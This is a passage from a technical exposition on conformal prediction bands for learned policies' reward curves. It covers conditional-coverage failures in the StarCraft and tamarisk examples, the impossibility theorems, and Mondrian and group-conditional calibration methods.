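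| 6 | 3.8% | **7.8%** | **36.6%** | **20.8%** | **31.8%** | **23.4%** |
| 7 | 5.6% | 8.3% | **22.2%** | **16.7%** | **15.3%** | **37.7%** |
| 8 | 7.7% | 12.2% | 15.2% | **17.1%** | **22.2%** | **28.6%** |
| 9 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 15.0% | **13.5%** | **28.6%** |
| 10 | 11.6% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | **28.6%** |

Of the 21 cells in bold, 13 have a miss rate significantly above 10%, compared with about one expected by chance. The 21 rates average 20.4%, twice the 10% allowed overall. The other 75 cells average 7.4%, and all 96 together average 10.2%, so the problem doesn't show in the overall figure. Since every combination of team sizes is equally likely at the start, these unweighted averages should be close to the true rates. The bold region holds 22% of the starting states and about 44% of the misses. The marginal guarantee would have allowed a miss rate of up to 46% there if the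 other cells had no misses.

These are also the battles a sensible commander would choose. If a commander attacks only with at least ten more units than the enemy, the curve has about a 20% chance of leaving a band labelled 90%. Dietterich and Hostetler say that the bands are not valid in this region, and that it is not safe to read the StarCraft bands as conditional. They suggest calibrating the region separately.

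They also do not report on which side the StarCraft curves left the band, though it would have been easy to count the misses above and below it separately. The side matters a good deal here. A strong Blue team that meets many reinforcements might destroy them all and score above the upper limit, or lose the battle and score below the lower one. A commander could live with the first kind of miss but would want to know about the second.

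They also don't explain why the misses fall where they do. Part of the reason may be that the forests predict poorly at the edge of the table. The 2,000 training rollouts come to about 21 per cell, barely enough to fill one leaf, so most leaves will mix neighbouring cells. A Blue team of 20 has only smaller teams as neighbours, so this mixing pulls its forecast in one direction. The six cells with 20 Blue units have an average miss rate of 26.5%. The opposite corner, with 5 Blue units against 10 Red ones, has a miss rate of 25.5%, which also fits this explanation.

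### How to look for clusters

A table of binomial tests can miss a cluster. A StarCraft cell contains about 52 test rollouts, so a miss rate of 10% means about five misses, and the test flags the cell at ten or more. It flags a cell with a true miss rate of 20% only about 61% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% only about a quarter of the time. The eight bold cells that the test did not flag may therefore be just as bad as some that it did. Detecting a true rate of 15% four times out of five would take about 250 test rollouts per cell, or 24,000 for the whole table, which is practical in a simulator but hardly so with a robot on a campus.

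Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 52 rollouts in each of 96 cells, about three cells would have ten or more misses even if every cell's true miss rate were 10%. The Bonferroni correction would reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold to 14 misses, but a cell with a true miss rate of 20% would then go undetected about six times out of seven.

Pooling neighbouring cells avoids much of this problem. The 21 bold cells together contain about 1,090 rollouts and 220 misses, more than eleven standard deviations above the expected 109. Dietterich and Hostetler drew the boundary of the region after seeing the table, which makes some excess inevitable, but far less than this. To avoid this bias, one can choose a region using half of the test rollouts and measure its miss rate on the other half. A repair also needs to be checked on separate rollouts, because a band adjusted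 to fit a bad region will look fine on the rollouts used to find it.

Each cell is an average. In the tamarisk table, the cell for two tamarisks and two native trees covers 210 arrangements, and a tamarisk at the top of the river is a bigger problem than one at the bottom because seeds spread best from the top. The band could fail for one arrangement and be too wide for another, and the table would not show it. Such a table is also possible only because two counts can describe a starting state. When a robot's starting state is a camera image, there is no obvious way to choose the rows and columns.

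One way around this is to have a computer search for the worst region. *Knowing What You Know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2021) searches among slabs. A slab is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. The search varies the weights and limits to find the slab with the lowest coverage among those above a minimum size, such as a tenth of the inputs. "Blue units minus Red units is at least 10" describes a slab, so this method could have found the StarCraft region without anyone looking at the table. It can miss a bad region that is not shaped like a slab. With many features, the search will always find some slab that looks bad by chance, so here too the final measurement needs fresh data.

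*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of conditional coverage as a classification problem. For reward curves, this would mean training a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the curve will leave the band. If the miss rate is 10% for every starting state, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 10% in the long run. If one does beat it on fresh rollouts, the miss rate must differ from 10% for some starting states.

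The size of the improvement also indicates how much the miss rate varies across starting states. Under squared error, the best possible classifier improves on always predicting 10% by the average squared distance between 10% and the true miss rate at each starting state. A crude classifier for StarCraft would predict 20.4% for the bold cells and 7.4% for the rest. If those were the true rates, it would improve the squared error by 0.0029, a typical deviation from 10% of about 5 percentage points. A better classifier might detect more variation. A classifier that shows no improvement may be too weak or may have had too few misses to learn from, so its result is some evidence that the miss rate is uniform but doesn't guarantee it.

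### Recht's criticism and Hullman's reply

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published a series of blog posts in 2024 asking what marginal guarantees are good for. Cherian's *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* restates the complaint with a university admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grades. The officer has one applicant and one set of past students to calibrate on, but the guarantee is an average over possible applicants and possible calibration sets. Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data and models, quotes Recht's sharper objection that the conformal guarantee rests on a confusion between the probability that the algorithm is correct and the probability that the prediction is correct.

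Recht's next objection, in Hullman's summary, is that people often want prediction bands for decisions that will change the distribution. This applies to the tamarisk manager who borrows money after seeing a wide band. The band was for the policy with the small budget, so its 90% coverage no longer applies once the manager changes the budget, and the new policy needs new rollouts and a new calibration. The band was still of some use, since it gave the manager a reason to change the plan.

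He also argues that when people have several chances to correct their mistakes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". A single best guess followed by corrections would then be nearly as good as a band. How far this holds for a learned policy depends on the task. An owner can call a robot back halfway across the campus, and a river manager can revise the budget every year, but a commander cannot easily undo a lost battle.

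Hullman's readers disputed the general claim. One noted that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining options are usually worse than those available at the start. Another accepted Recht's view for long series of low-stakes decisions but not for a single big one. His example is a candidate with a predicted 49% of the vote and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best single guess is that the candidate loses, but if the errors are normally distributed, the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning.

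Recht's last complaint in this exchange is that researchers value the guarantee whether or not the intervals are useful. For example, two calibration rollouts are enough to guarantee 95% coverage, but the resulting interval is the whole number line.

Recht has since taken this further. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes forecasting methods that only correct their own past errors, and it includes conformal prediction among the applications. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), Recht writes that a forecaster can do well on any measure of calibration fixed in advance without knowing anything about the subject. These methods work on sequences of forecasts with feedback after each one, so the argument does not carry over directly to a band computed once before launch. But the rank argument for split conformal prediction does not depend on the predictor's quality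 either, so an operator cannot infer from a 90% coverage record how well anyone understands the robot. The width of the bands and how they change between starting states are more informative.

Recht's argument also allows a stricter test. He says a forecaster can be right separately for each part of the data, such as each basketball player whose free throws they predict. Someone has to name the parts beforehand, which for a robot could be dry and rainy mornings.

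Hullman accepts these limitations but not the conclusion. She compares them to old complaints about confidence intervals, which also offer a guarantee about the method when people want a guarantee about the case in front of them. No method captures all the uncertainty, so she thinks one has to ask what decision the person faces and what they would use instead of conformal prediction. In her view, Recht seems to overlook methods that achieve weaker forms of conditional coverage. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), she lists as a common misconception the belief that conformal prediction can provide only marginal coverage.

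Her main example is a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. The hospital could always show the doctor the network's best guess, or its best five, but a conformal set varies in size, so the doctor can tell from a large one that the case is hard. A large set might also remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would have overlooked, or distract them with ones that do not apply. Similarly, the tamarisk manager can learn from the bands that one river is much less predictable than another, even if neither band has exactly 90% coverage. This only helps if the bands are wider where outcomes are less predictable. In StarCraft, the band for 18 Blue units against 6 Red ones is only slightly wider than the band for 6 against 5, but the miss rates in these cells are 20.8% and 2.0%, so a commander would be wrong to infer similar reliability from the similar widths.

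Experiments on whether people decide better with such sets have had mixed results so far. Hullman describes one from her lab in which people labelled images. Some had no help, while others saw a computer vision model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with 95% coverage. On images like those the model had trained on, the sets offered little advantage over the other displays and lowered accuracy for some types of image. On altered images, people with the sets were slightly more accurate, even though the sets grew to an average of about 61 labels for the harder images.

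The altered images broke the exchangeability assumption, so the 95% guarantee no longer applied. Across all the altered images the lab generated, the sets still contained the right label more than 80% of the time, while the model's top label was right 43% of the time. Hullman takes this as a hint that conformal sets may be most useful where people expect conditions to change and want a forecast that gets worse slowly. She doubts anyone can reliably tell in advance when that will be the case.

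Researchers replying under Hullman's first post reported a clearer benefit in their preregistered randomised trial. People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given sets of a fixed size with the same coverage guarantee. The shared guarantee cannot explain the difference, which fits Hullman's idea that people learn something from the size of a set.

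## Why can no method guarantee coverage at every starting state?

In StarCraft, the 90% bands missed about 20% of the reward curves when Blue outnumbered Red by ten or more. An operator would prefer a method whose bands contain 90% of the curves from every starting state. Statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee this from finite data if it must work for any distribution and starting states never repeat. The proofs are short, and they show which of these conditions an operator can avoid.

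### The exact results

A method guarantees conditional coverage if, for every distribution of starting states and rewards, its coverage given the starting state is at least 1−α for almost every starting state, meaning all except a set with probability zero. This coverage is an average over the new rollout and the rollouts used to build the interval.

The theorems concern non-atoms, which are starting states that each have probability zero. The breakfast robot's starting states are non-atoms because they include its exact position and battery charge, and the robot will never start from exactly the same values twice. An atom is a state with positive probability, such as the river with native trees in all seven stretches, which occurs once in 2,187 rollouts on average.

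Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that if a method guarantees conditional coverage and the reward can be any number, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α at almost every non-atom. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that the length of such a method's sets is unbounded in every neighbourhood of a non-atom. Barber and colleagues restate both results as one, that the expected length is infinite at almost every non-atom.

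Vovk's probability of 1−α cannot be raised, because a method could ignore the data and randomly report the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. For α = 0.1, this gives exactly the required coverage at every starting state but no useful information to the operator. Lei and Wasserman state their result with probability 1, but their proof assumes that coverage holds for each data set, not just on average over data sets.

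The results apply to every method, conformal or not, and to any finite number of rollouts. Even in an environment where the reward is always 5, a method that guarantees coverage at every starting state has to give infinitely long intervals, because the guarantee must also hold in other environments that would have produced the same data.

### Changing the world where nobody has looked

Suppose a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage and the operator has 4,000 rollouts.

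1. Pick a non-atom s₀ and a region around it so small that only one rollout in four million starts there. Such a region exists because s₀ itself has probability zero. The chance that any of the 4,000 rollouts starts in it is at most 0.1%.
2. Pick any reward, such as −1,000,000. Imagine a second world that matches the real one, except that every rollout from the region earns exactly −1,000,000.
3. The two worlds produce the same data unless a rollout starts in the region. With probability at least 99.9%, the method therefore reports the same intervals in both.
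4. In the second world, the method has 90% coverage in the region only if its intervals there contain −1,000,000 with probability at least 90%.
5. In the real world, the intervals must then contain −1,000,000 with probability at least 89.9%. Choosing a smaller region brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes.

The choice of −1,000,000 was arbitrary, so the same holds for every other reward. Vovk uses this argument when there are finitely many outcomes. When the reward can be any number, he instead spreads the rewards in the region evenly over a huge range, as do Lei and Wasserman. If the rewards are spread between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, a set that contains 90% of them must have a length of at least 1.8 million, and the range can be as large as we like.

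This argument does not affect marginal coverage, because even if the intervals missed every rollout from the region, the overall miss rate would rise by at most one in four million.

An operator who wants only the average reward from a given starting state has a similar problem. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) cites impossibility results on confidence intervals for a conditional mean or median, again when no single starting state has positive probability.

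### When the reward has limits

Rewards often have a known minimum and maximum, so intervals need not be infinitely long. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues covers this case. If no single starting state has positive probability, a method that guarantees 1−α coverage at every starting state must, at each one, include every possible outcome in its interval with probability at least 1−α.

In StarCraft, Blue can lose at most 20 units and destroy at most 25, including reinforcements, so the total reward lies between −20 and +25, apart from the small noise added to break ties. If the units also started at random positions, so that no two battles began alike, an interval with guaranteed 90% coverage at every starting state would have to contain −20 and +25 each at least 90% of the time. It would contain both, and so the full range, at least 80% of the time. Its average width would be at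 least 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Knowing the team sizes narrows the range only a little. With 18 Blue units against 6 Red ones, the total lies between −18 and +21, a width of 39. Dietterich and Hostetler computed a band about half that wide for such a battle.

### Coverage on every large region

Few operators care about a region that comes up once in four million rollouts, so Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement. They asked for coverage of at least 1−α on every region of starting states that has probability at least p, whatever its shape. With p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, no region containing at least 5% of starting states could have a miss rate above 10%.

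The operator can achieve this crudely by running ordinary conformal prediction at a marginal coverage of 1−αp, because a region's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by the region's probability. For α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, that coverage is 1 − 0.005 = 99.5%.

A finite interval at 99.5% requires at least 199 calibration rollouts, compared with 9 at 90%. The interval also widens by an amount that depends on how often large errors occur. The table gives the figures for α = 0.1. Its last two columns compare the width with that of an ordinary 90% interval, for normally distributed errors and for errors with a double exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common.

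| Smallest region, p | Marginal coverage needed | Minimum calibration rollouts | Width, normal errors | Width, double exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no regions) | 90% | 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 49 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 199 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 999 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 99.99% | 9,999 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that no cleverer method can do much better. Let L(1−a) be the smallest average width that gives marginal coverage of 1−a, for someone who knows the true distribution. If no starting state is an atom, any method that guarantees coverage on all regions of probability p has an average width of at least

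(1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαp),

where c is whichever number between 0 and 1 makes the expression smallest. The number c comes from a trick that reduces the average width by sometimes reporting an empty set. An operator can run conformal prediction at the even higher coverage of 1−cαp and then, at random, replace some of the intervals with empty sets.

The trick can reduce the average width only slightly. The fraction in the formula is never below 1−α, and L(1−cαp) is never below L(1−αp). So for α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, no method can be more than 10% narrower on average than the best intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. If the errors are also normal and the same size everywhere, the formula is smallest at c = 1, and the trick doesn't reduce the width at all. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) accordingly describes coverage on all large regions as a trivial corollary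 of unconditional methods.

A guarantee for every region with probability 5% is demanding, even though 4,000 rollouts put about 200 in each, because "every region" includes regions that nobody would think of. Imagine a library of a trillion recorded rollouts, each with its own starting state. If rollouts are drawn at random from this library, the chance of a repeat in 4,000 draws is less than one in 60,000, so the operator cannot distinguish the library from the real world. In the library, each starting state has only one recorded outcome, so the starting states of the 5% of rollouts with the most extreme outcomes form a region with probability 5%. The guarantee requires the intervals to contain 90% of these outcomes too, which limits the overall miss rate to about 10% of 5%, or 0.5%.

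Restricting the regions in advance avoids this if the restriction is strict enough. Barber and colleagues considered regions that each contain all states within some distance of a given state. Even for these, the same lower bound on width applies if each starting state is described by at least 2n+1 measurements, where n is the number of rollouts. This result requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data, as it does for conformal methods. With 4,000 rollouts, the bound applies from 8,001 measurements upward, and a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000.

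They left open whether a method could adapt to the distribution, giving coverage on small regions when the distribution is well behaved and only marginal coverage when it is not. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) still says that weaker definitions can only partly get around the impossibility result.

### Starting states that come up again

Dietterich and Hostetler cite the impossibility results to explain why their bands have only a marginal guarantee. But the theorems do not apply to the paper's test problems, which have finitely many starting states (2,187 rivers and 96 combinations of team sizes), each of which is an atom, meaning it has positive probability.

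At an atom, Vovk's method keeps only the calibration rollouts that began in the same state as the new rollout and takes the usual rank among them, which gives at least 90% coverage at that state. If there are fewer than nine such rollouts, the method has to report the full range of possible rewards. It guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because at a non-atom the method always reports the full range.

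In StarCraft, calibrating separately for each combination of team sizes would have been feasible. With 2,000 calibration rollouts, each combination would get about 21, and the chance that all 96 get at least nine is close to 90%. The bands would be less stable, though, because each margin would be set by the second largest of about 21 scores.

In the tamarisk problem, most rivers appear once or not at all in 2,000 calibration rollouts. It would take about 59,000 rollouts to have a 96% chance that every river appears at least nine times.

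### Assuming that similar states behave similarly

The proof relies on a world in which rewards change abruptly in a tiny region. If the operator can rule out such changes, rollouts from nearby states are informative about s₀. Suppose that within a small region, moving from one starting state to another changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most 2 percentage points. If the same interval is used throughout the region and its average coverage there is 90%, then its coverage is at least 88% at every state in the region. This guarantee falls slightly short of 90%, and it depends on the 2-point bound, which has to come from knowledge of the robot.

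Lei and Wasserman make a similar assumption, but their method works without knowing the figure. They assume that the distribution of outcomes changes at most in proportion to the distance between starting states, the starting states are spread over a cube without gaps, and the outcome densities are smooth. Their method divides the cube into small cells and calibrates separately in each. As the data grow and the cells shrink, any shortfall in coverage below 1−α shrinks to zero at every starting state.

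This convergence can be very slow. Under the most basic form of Lei and Wasserman's smoothness conditions, the difference between their band and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/(d+3)), where d is the number of measurements describing a starting state. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the difference takes 16 times as much data when d is 1 and 8,192 times as much when d is 10. Lei and Wasserman prove that no other method has a faster rate under the same assumptions, and they say that their bands are unsuitable for problems with many dimensions. An operator also can't use the result to work out how close the coverage is to 90% after 4,000 rollouts, because that depends on unknown constants.

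Other assumptions make exact or approximate conditional coverage possible. Vovk mentions intervals with exact conditional coverage for a linear model with normal errors. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

A learned policy's rewards may not even change smoothly with the starting state. A robot that shuts down at a certain battery level may deliver breakfast from one starting charge but stop outside the door if it starts with slightly less. A policy may also switch to a different route when one sensor reading passes a threshold. Random variation during the trip smooths out such jumps, but an operator would have to know by how much.

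### Starting again from the same state

The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists another exception, which is knowing the true distribution or postulating one, as Bayesian statisticians do. A simulator is a postulated distribution that can supply any number of rollouts. If it can be reset, the operator can set it to today's starting state, run the policy repeatedly, and calibrate on those rollouts alone. They are exchangeable with a new rollout from the same state, so the rank argument gives coverage at that state. The theorems do not rule this out because they assume that starting states are drawn at random.

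The minimum number of fresh rollouts is the same as for marginal coverage, 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. These minimums assume that the operator already has a prediction to score the rollouts against. For the final reward, the operator can instead report the range from the lowest to the highest of n simulated results, which requires no prediction. A new result falls outside this range with probability 2/(n+1), so the operator needs 19 rollouts for 90% coverage and 199 for 99%. For a band around the whole curve, SBox works as before but needs some additional rollouts to estimate the means and standard deviations.

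Dietterich and Hostetler ran both of their test problems in simulators, and simulated 9,000 tamarisk rollouts from random starting states. A manager with one river could instead run all 9,000 rollouts on that river and get a band with 90% coverage for it, without quantile forests. Nine rollouts for each of the 2,187 rivers would come to 19,683, a third of the number needed when the rivers are picked at random. SQBox is more useful when the rollouts come from a real robot, when there is no time to simulate, or when nobody can enter the full starting state into the simulator, for example because a camera image does not show whether the cafeteria is locked.

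Coverage in the simulator carries over to the real world only as far as the simulator is accurate. Suppose the cafeteria is locked on 5% of mornings, the simulator leaves this out, and a locked door always takes the reward curve outside the band. A band with 90% coverage in the simulator then has 85.5% coverage on the real campus, so its miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. A band with 99% coverage in the simulator has about 94%, so its miss rate rises from 1% to nearly 6%. The same simulator error therefore matters more when the operator wants higher coverage. More simulated rollouts cannot reduce this error, and checking the 99% figure directly would take real rollouts from the same starting state, which the operator does not have.

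An operator with some real rollouts from other starting states can still correct for the simulator's errors on average. For each real rollout, the operator simulates a band from the same starting state and scores how far the real curve goes outside it. The operator uses these scores to set a margin in the usual way. The resulting band is valid for the real robot however poor the simulator is, but its guarantee is again only marginal.

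## Can coverage be guaranteed for groups of starting states, or near a particular one?

SQBox adds the same margin, βσₜ, to every inner band, and in StarCraft this margin was too small for battles in which Blue greatly outnumbered Red. When 18 Blue units faced 6 Red ones, for example, 20.8% of the curves left the 90% band. Because SQBox reduces each curve to one score, an operator can calibrate the scores with any method for single predictions, including methods that let β depend on the starting state. The operator can take β from rollouts in the same group, from a regression on several groups at once, or from rollouts that began in similar states.

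### A separate margin for each group

Dietterich and Hostetler suggest dividing the starting states into regions and calibrating each one separately if the intervals miss too often in some of them. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. *Conformal Prediction* explains that the name refers to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known pictures divide the canvas into rectangles.

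1. Divide the starting states into groups that do not overlap, before opening the calibration data.
2. Compute the calibration scores as usual and sort them by group.
3. In a group G with n_G scores, take the score in position ⌈(1−α)(n_G+1)⌉ and call it β_G.
4. For a new starting state, find its group and use that group's β_G.

The rank argument applies within each group, so the band contains the curve with probability at least 1−α in every group. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n_G+1). *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) adds that each group can have its own score. For example, a commander could estimate σₜ from lopsided battles alone, though this would use up some of that group's rollouts.

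With only two groups, calibrating each separately has little downside. Blue leads by at least ten units in 21 of the 96 combinations of team sizes, so about 437 of 2,000 calibration rollouts would fall into that group, and the 395th smallest score among them would set its margin. The miss rate is 20.4% in these lopsided battles and 7.4% in the others. If the scores in each group followed an exponential distribution, bringing both rates to 10% would take a margin 45% larger for the lopsided battles and 12% smaller for the rest, and the average margin would hardly change. Dietterich and Hostetler propose this method but report no results for it.

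The new guarantee still holds only on average over the group. Under the same exponential assumption, the miss rate for 18 against 6 would fall to about 10%, but the intervals would still miss about 15% of the time in battles with 20 Blue units.

Finer groups need more data. Each group needs at least 9 calibration rollouts for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01, so calibrating all 96 combinations separately takes at least 864 rollouts for α = 0.1 and 9,504 for α = 0.01. These totals assume that the operator can set the team sizes in the simulator. If the game draws them at random, some combinations come up less often than others, and it takes about 13,000 rollouts to have a 90% chance of getting at least 99 in every combination.

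At the minimum, the margin is the worst score seen in the group. The table shows the effect on a 90% band if the scores are exponentially distributed. Its last two columns compare the margin with the one that would give exactly 90% coverage.

| Rollouts per group | Total for 96 groups | Score that sets the margin | Average excess | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
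| 9 | 864 | largest of 9 | 23% | 54% |
| 19 | 1,824 | 18th of 19 | 11% | 33% |
| 49 | 4,704 | 45th of 49 | 4% | 19% |
| 99 | 9,504 | 90th of 99 | 2% | 13% |

With nine rollouts, the bands are somewhat too wide on average, but the bigger problem is how much the margin depends on which nine the operator happened to get.

*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that data are often scarcest where outcomes vary most, which is where separate calibration would help most. StarCraft doesn't have this problem because every combination is equally likely. In the tamarisk problem, a river with tamarisks in all seven stretches occurs once in 2,187 rollouts.

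According to the same study, separate calibration is unnecessary if the scores have the same distribution in every group, because one common margin then gives each group the right coverage. An operator with too few rollouts for separate margins might therefore do better to make the score's distribution more similar across groups, for instance by dividing each exceedance by a scale that depends on the starting state as well as the time step.

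Separate margins also cannot make a band narrower than SQBox's inner band, so the band for rivers that start without tamarisks might still be too wide even if β fell to zero.

### Groups chosen by looking at the misses

The calibration misses are a tempting guide to which starting states need their own margin. But if they decide the groups, the guarantee fails.

Suppose all 96 combinations have a true miss rate of 10%, and each has 21 calibration rollouts. By chance, about 35% of the combinations will show three or more misses. An operator might group these as "difficult" and the others as "easy", then recalibrate both groups on the same rollouts. In the easy group, only about 6% of the calibration curves lie outside the old band, so recalibration shrinks the margin. New rollouts would still miss the old band 10% of the time, so about 14% of them will fall outside the narrower band, which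 is labelled 90%. In the difficult group, recalibration widens the margin unnecessarily, and only about 6% of new rollouts will fall outside the band.

*Conformal Prediction* states that, in a safe grouping, a rollout's group may depend on the other rollouts but not on their order. For example, an operator may split the battles at the median number of Blue units if the median includes the new battle. Splitting by misses breaks this rule because the operator doesn't yet know whether the new rollout will miss, and so can't treat it like the others.

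Dietterich and Hostetler used the test rollouts to find their StarCraft region, which avoids most of the problem. The calibration rollouts influenced the choice of region only through β, so reusing them should do little harm, and a fresh calibration set would avoid any. Dietterich and Hostetler also suggest splitting a problem into more and more regions as the data allow. Each split chosen after looking at the misses needs calibration rollouts that weren't used to choose it.

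### Groups that overlap

A commander may care about several overlapping groups, such as battles in which Blue leads by at least ten units, battles with at least 18 Blue units, and battles with only 5 or 6 Red units. A battle of 18 Blue units against 6 Red belongs to all three. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for every combination of these properties, up to 8 groups for three properties and 1,024 for ten.

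Barber and colleagues instead calibrate each group separately and use the largest margin among the groups containing the starting state. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) note in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that the resulting intervals systematically cover more often than the target rate.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) fits all the margins together. Each group gets a coefficient, and β(s) is the sum of the coefficients of the groups that contain s. Suppose the coefficients were 2.0 for all battles, 0.8 for a lead of ten, 0.3 for 18 Blue units and −0.1 for a small Red team. Then β would be 3.0 for 18 against 6, which is in all four groups, and 2.0 for 10 against 10, which is only in the first.

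The method finds the coefficients by quantile regression on the scores, and it includes the new rollout.

1. Choose a candidate value for the new rollout's unknown score and add it to the n calibration scores.
2. Fit the coefficients with the usual unequal penalty, which for α = 0.1 is 0.9 per unit above β(s) and 0.1 per unit below.
3. Keep the candidate if it is no larger than the β(s) fitted for the new rollout.
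4. Repeat for other candidates. The largest one that passes is the margin for this launch.

Raising a group's coefficient slightly lowers the total penalty by 0.9 per unit of increase for every score in that group above its β(s), and raises it by 0.1 for every score below. At the best fit, these changes cancel, so one in ten of the group's scores lies above, apart from scores exactly on the fitted value. This holds for every group at once, however much they overlap. The new rollout enters the fit in the same way as the other n, so the chance that its score lies above, given that it belongs to the group, is also about one in ten. With a single group that contains every starting state, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

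For a collection of |𝒢| groups, the guarantee for each group G is

1−α ≤ P(curve inside band | s ∈ G) ≤ 1−α + |𝒢| / ((n+1) P₀(G)).

The coverage above 1−α comes from scores that exactly equal the fitted value, which the method counts as inside the interval. There is usually at most one such score per coefficient. A randomised version counts only some of them, and its coverage is exactly 1−α in every group.

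With 2,000 calibration rollouts and four groups (the three above plus all battles), the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points for battles in which Blue leads by ten and at most 1.1 points for battles with at least 18 Blue units.

The bound on excess coverage grows with the number of groups. Suppose the commander wants coverage for each of the 16 Blue team sizes and each of the 6 Red ones, which makes 22 groups. The excess could then be up to 6.6 points for a given Red team size. For a given Blue team size the bound is 17.6 points, which puts the upper limit on coverage above 100%. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the bound does not rule out bands that are much too wide. For groups that do not overlap, Mondrian calibration has a tighter bound.

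Coverage is guaranteed only for the groups the commander names. The bands could still miss too often when at least 18 Blue units meet 5 or 6 Red ones, if fewer misses in other battles offset this. To rule this out, the commander has to add that combination as another group.

Such methods need not widen the intervals on average. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports a simulation with 20 overlapping groups, defined by whether each of ten yes-or-no features was 0 or 1. Split conformal prediction covered too little in groups with variable outcomes and too much in the others. BatchGCP, the group method of Jung and colleagues, came very close to the target coverage in all 20 groups, and its intervals were about as long on average as the split conformal ones. A third method, which uses a neural network in place of a few coefficients and also searches for short intervals, had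 the same coverage as BatchGCP with considerably shorter intervals.

### Weights instead of groups

Gibbs and colleagues derive their method from a more general statement. Coverage is 1−α at every starting state exactly when

E[f(s) × (1{curve inside band} − (1−α))] = 0

for every function f of the starting state. The term 1{curve inside band} is 1 if the curve stays inside and 0 if it does not. No method can achieve this for every f without further assumptions, so they require it only for a chosen class. The constant function f = 1 gives marginal coverage, and a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives group coverage.

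Functions with values in between give weighted averages. If f is never negative, the condition means that coverage is 1−α when battles occur with probability proportional to P₀ times f. A commander could choose an f that is 1 at 18 against 6 and falls gradually for less similar battles, which avoids a sharp boundary between a lead of nine and a lead of ten.

In a simulation with one input, Gibbs and colleagues used five bell-shaped weights centred at different inputs. Their method produced a band that followed the shape of the data, while split conformal prediction produced one of constant width. Their method's coverage was on target overall and under both of the narrow weights.

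If the class can approximate any weighting, exact coverage is impossible, and the method instead estimates the coverage under each weighting. In another simulation, these estimates agreed with the measured coverage for the two weightings tested. An operator might learn from such an estimate that a band labelled 90% has only, say, 86% coverage near today's starting state.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) raises two objections. Users have to choose the class in advance, which takes precise knowledge of the changes they expect, and the prediction sets can be larger, partly because the guarantee is stronger. The first objection seems more serious for a learned policy, because users often don't know which starting states are difficult until the policy has run.

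*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input. A commander could then ask for 90% coverage among battles that end with a negative total reward, which matter most. The bound on the coverage error holds with probability 1−δ over the calibration data. It grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the probability of the group. With 2,000 rollouts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one term of the bound alone is 27 percentage points for a group that holds 22% of battles. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to help the commander at this sample size.

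### Fitting the margins once

The method of Gibbs and colleagues must solve a new optimisation problem for every launch. A simpler method, used by BatchGCP, fits the coefficients once, on the calibration rollouts alone, and reuses the resulting β(s) for every launch. Because the new rollout is not used in the fit, its score is more likely to lie above β(s) than the calibration scores used to fit it. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that this method's coverage could be far too low, even with sample sizes that might be considered large.

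Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, works out how large the shortfall can be. With d groups and n calibration rollouts, the miss rate in every group G is, with high probability, at most

α + c × [√(α (d log n + t) / (P₀(G) n)) + (d log n + t) / (P₀(G) n)],

where t sets how high that probability is and c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Jung and colleagues had needed the scores to be smoothly distributed for their bound, but Duchi's needs no such assumption.

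Duchi does not give a value for c, so an operator can't calculate the worst case for 2,000 rollouts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the simpler method's error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), while the error of the full method, which includes the new rollout, shrinks in proportion to d/n. For four groups and 2,000 rollouts, √(d/n) is 4.5% and d/n is 0.2%. Four times as much data would halve the first and quarter the second. The comparison is not entirely fair to the simpler method, because Duchi's bound applies to the calibration set in hand, while the full method's bound is an average over calibration sets.

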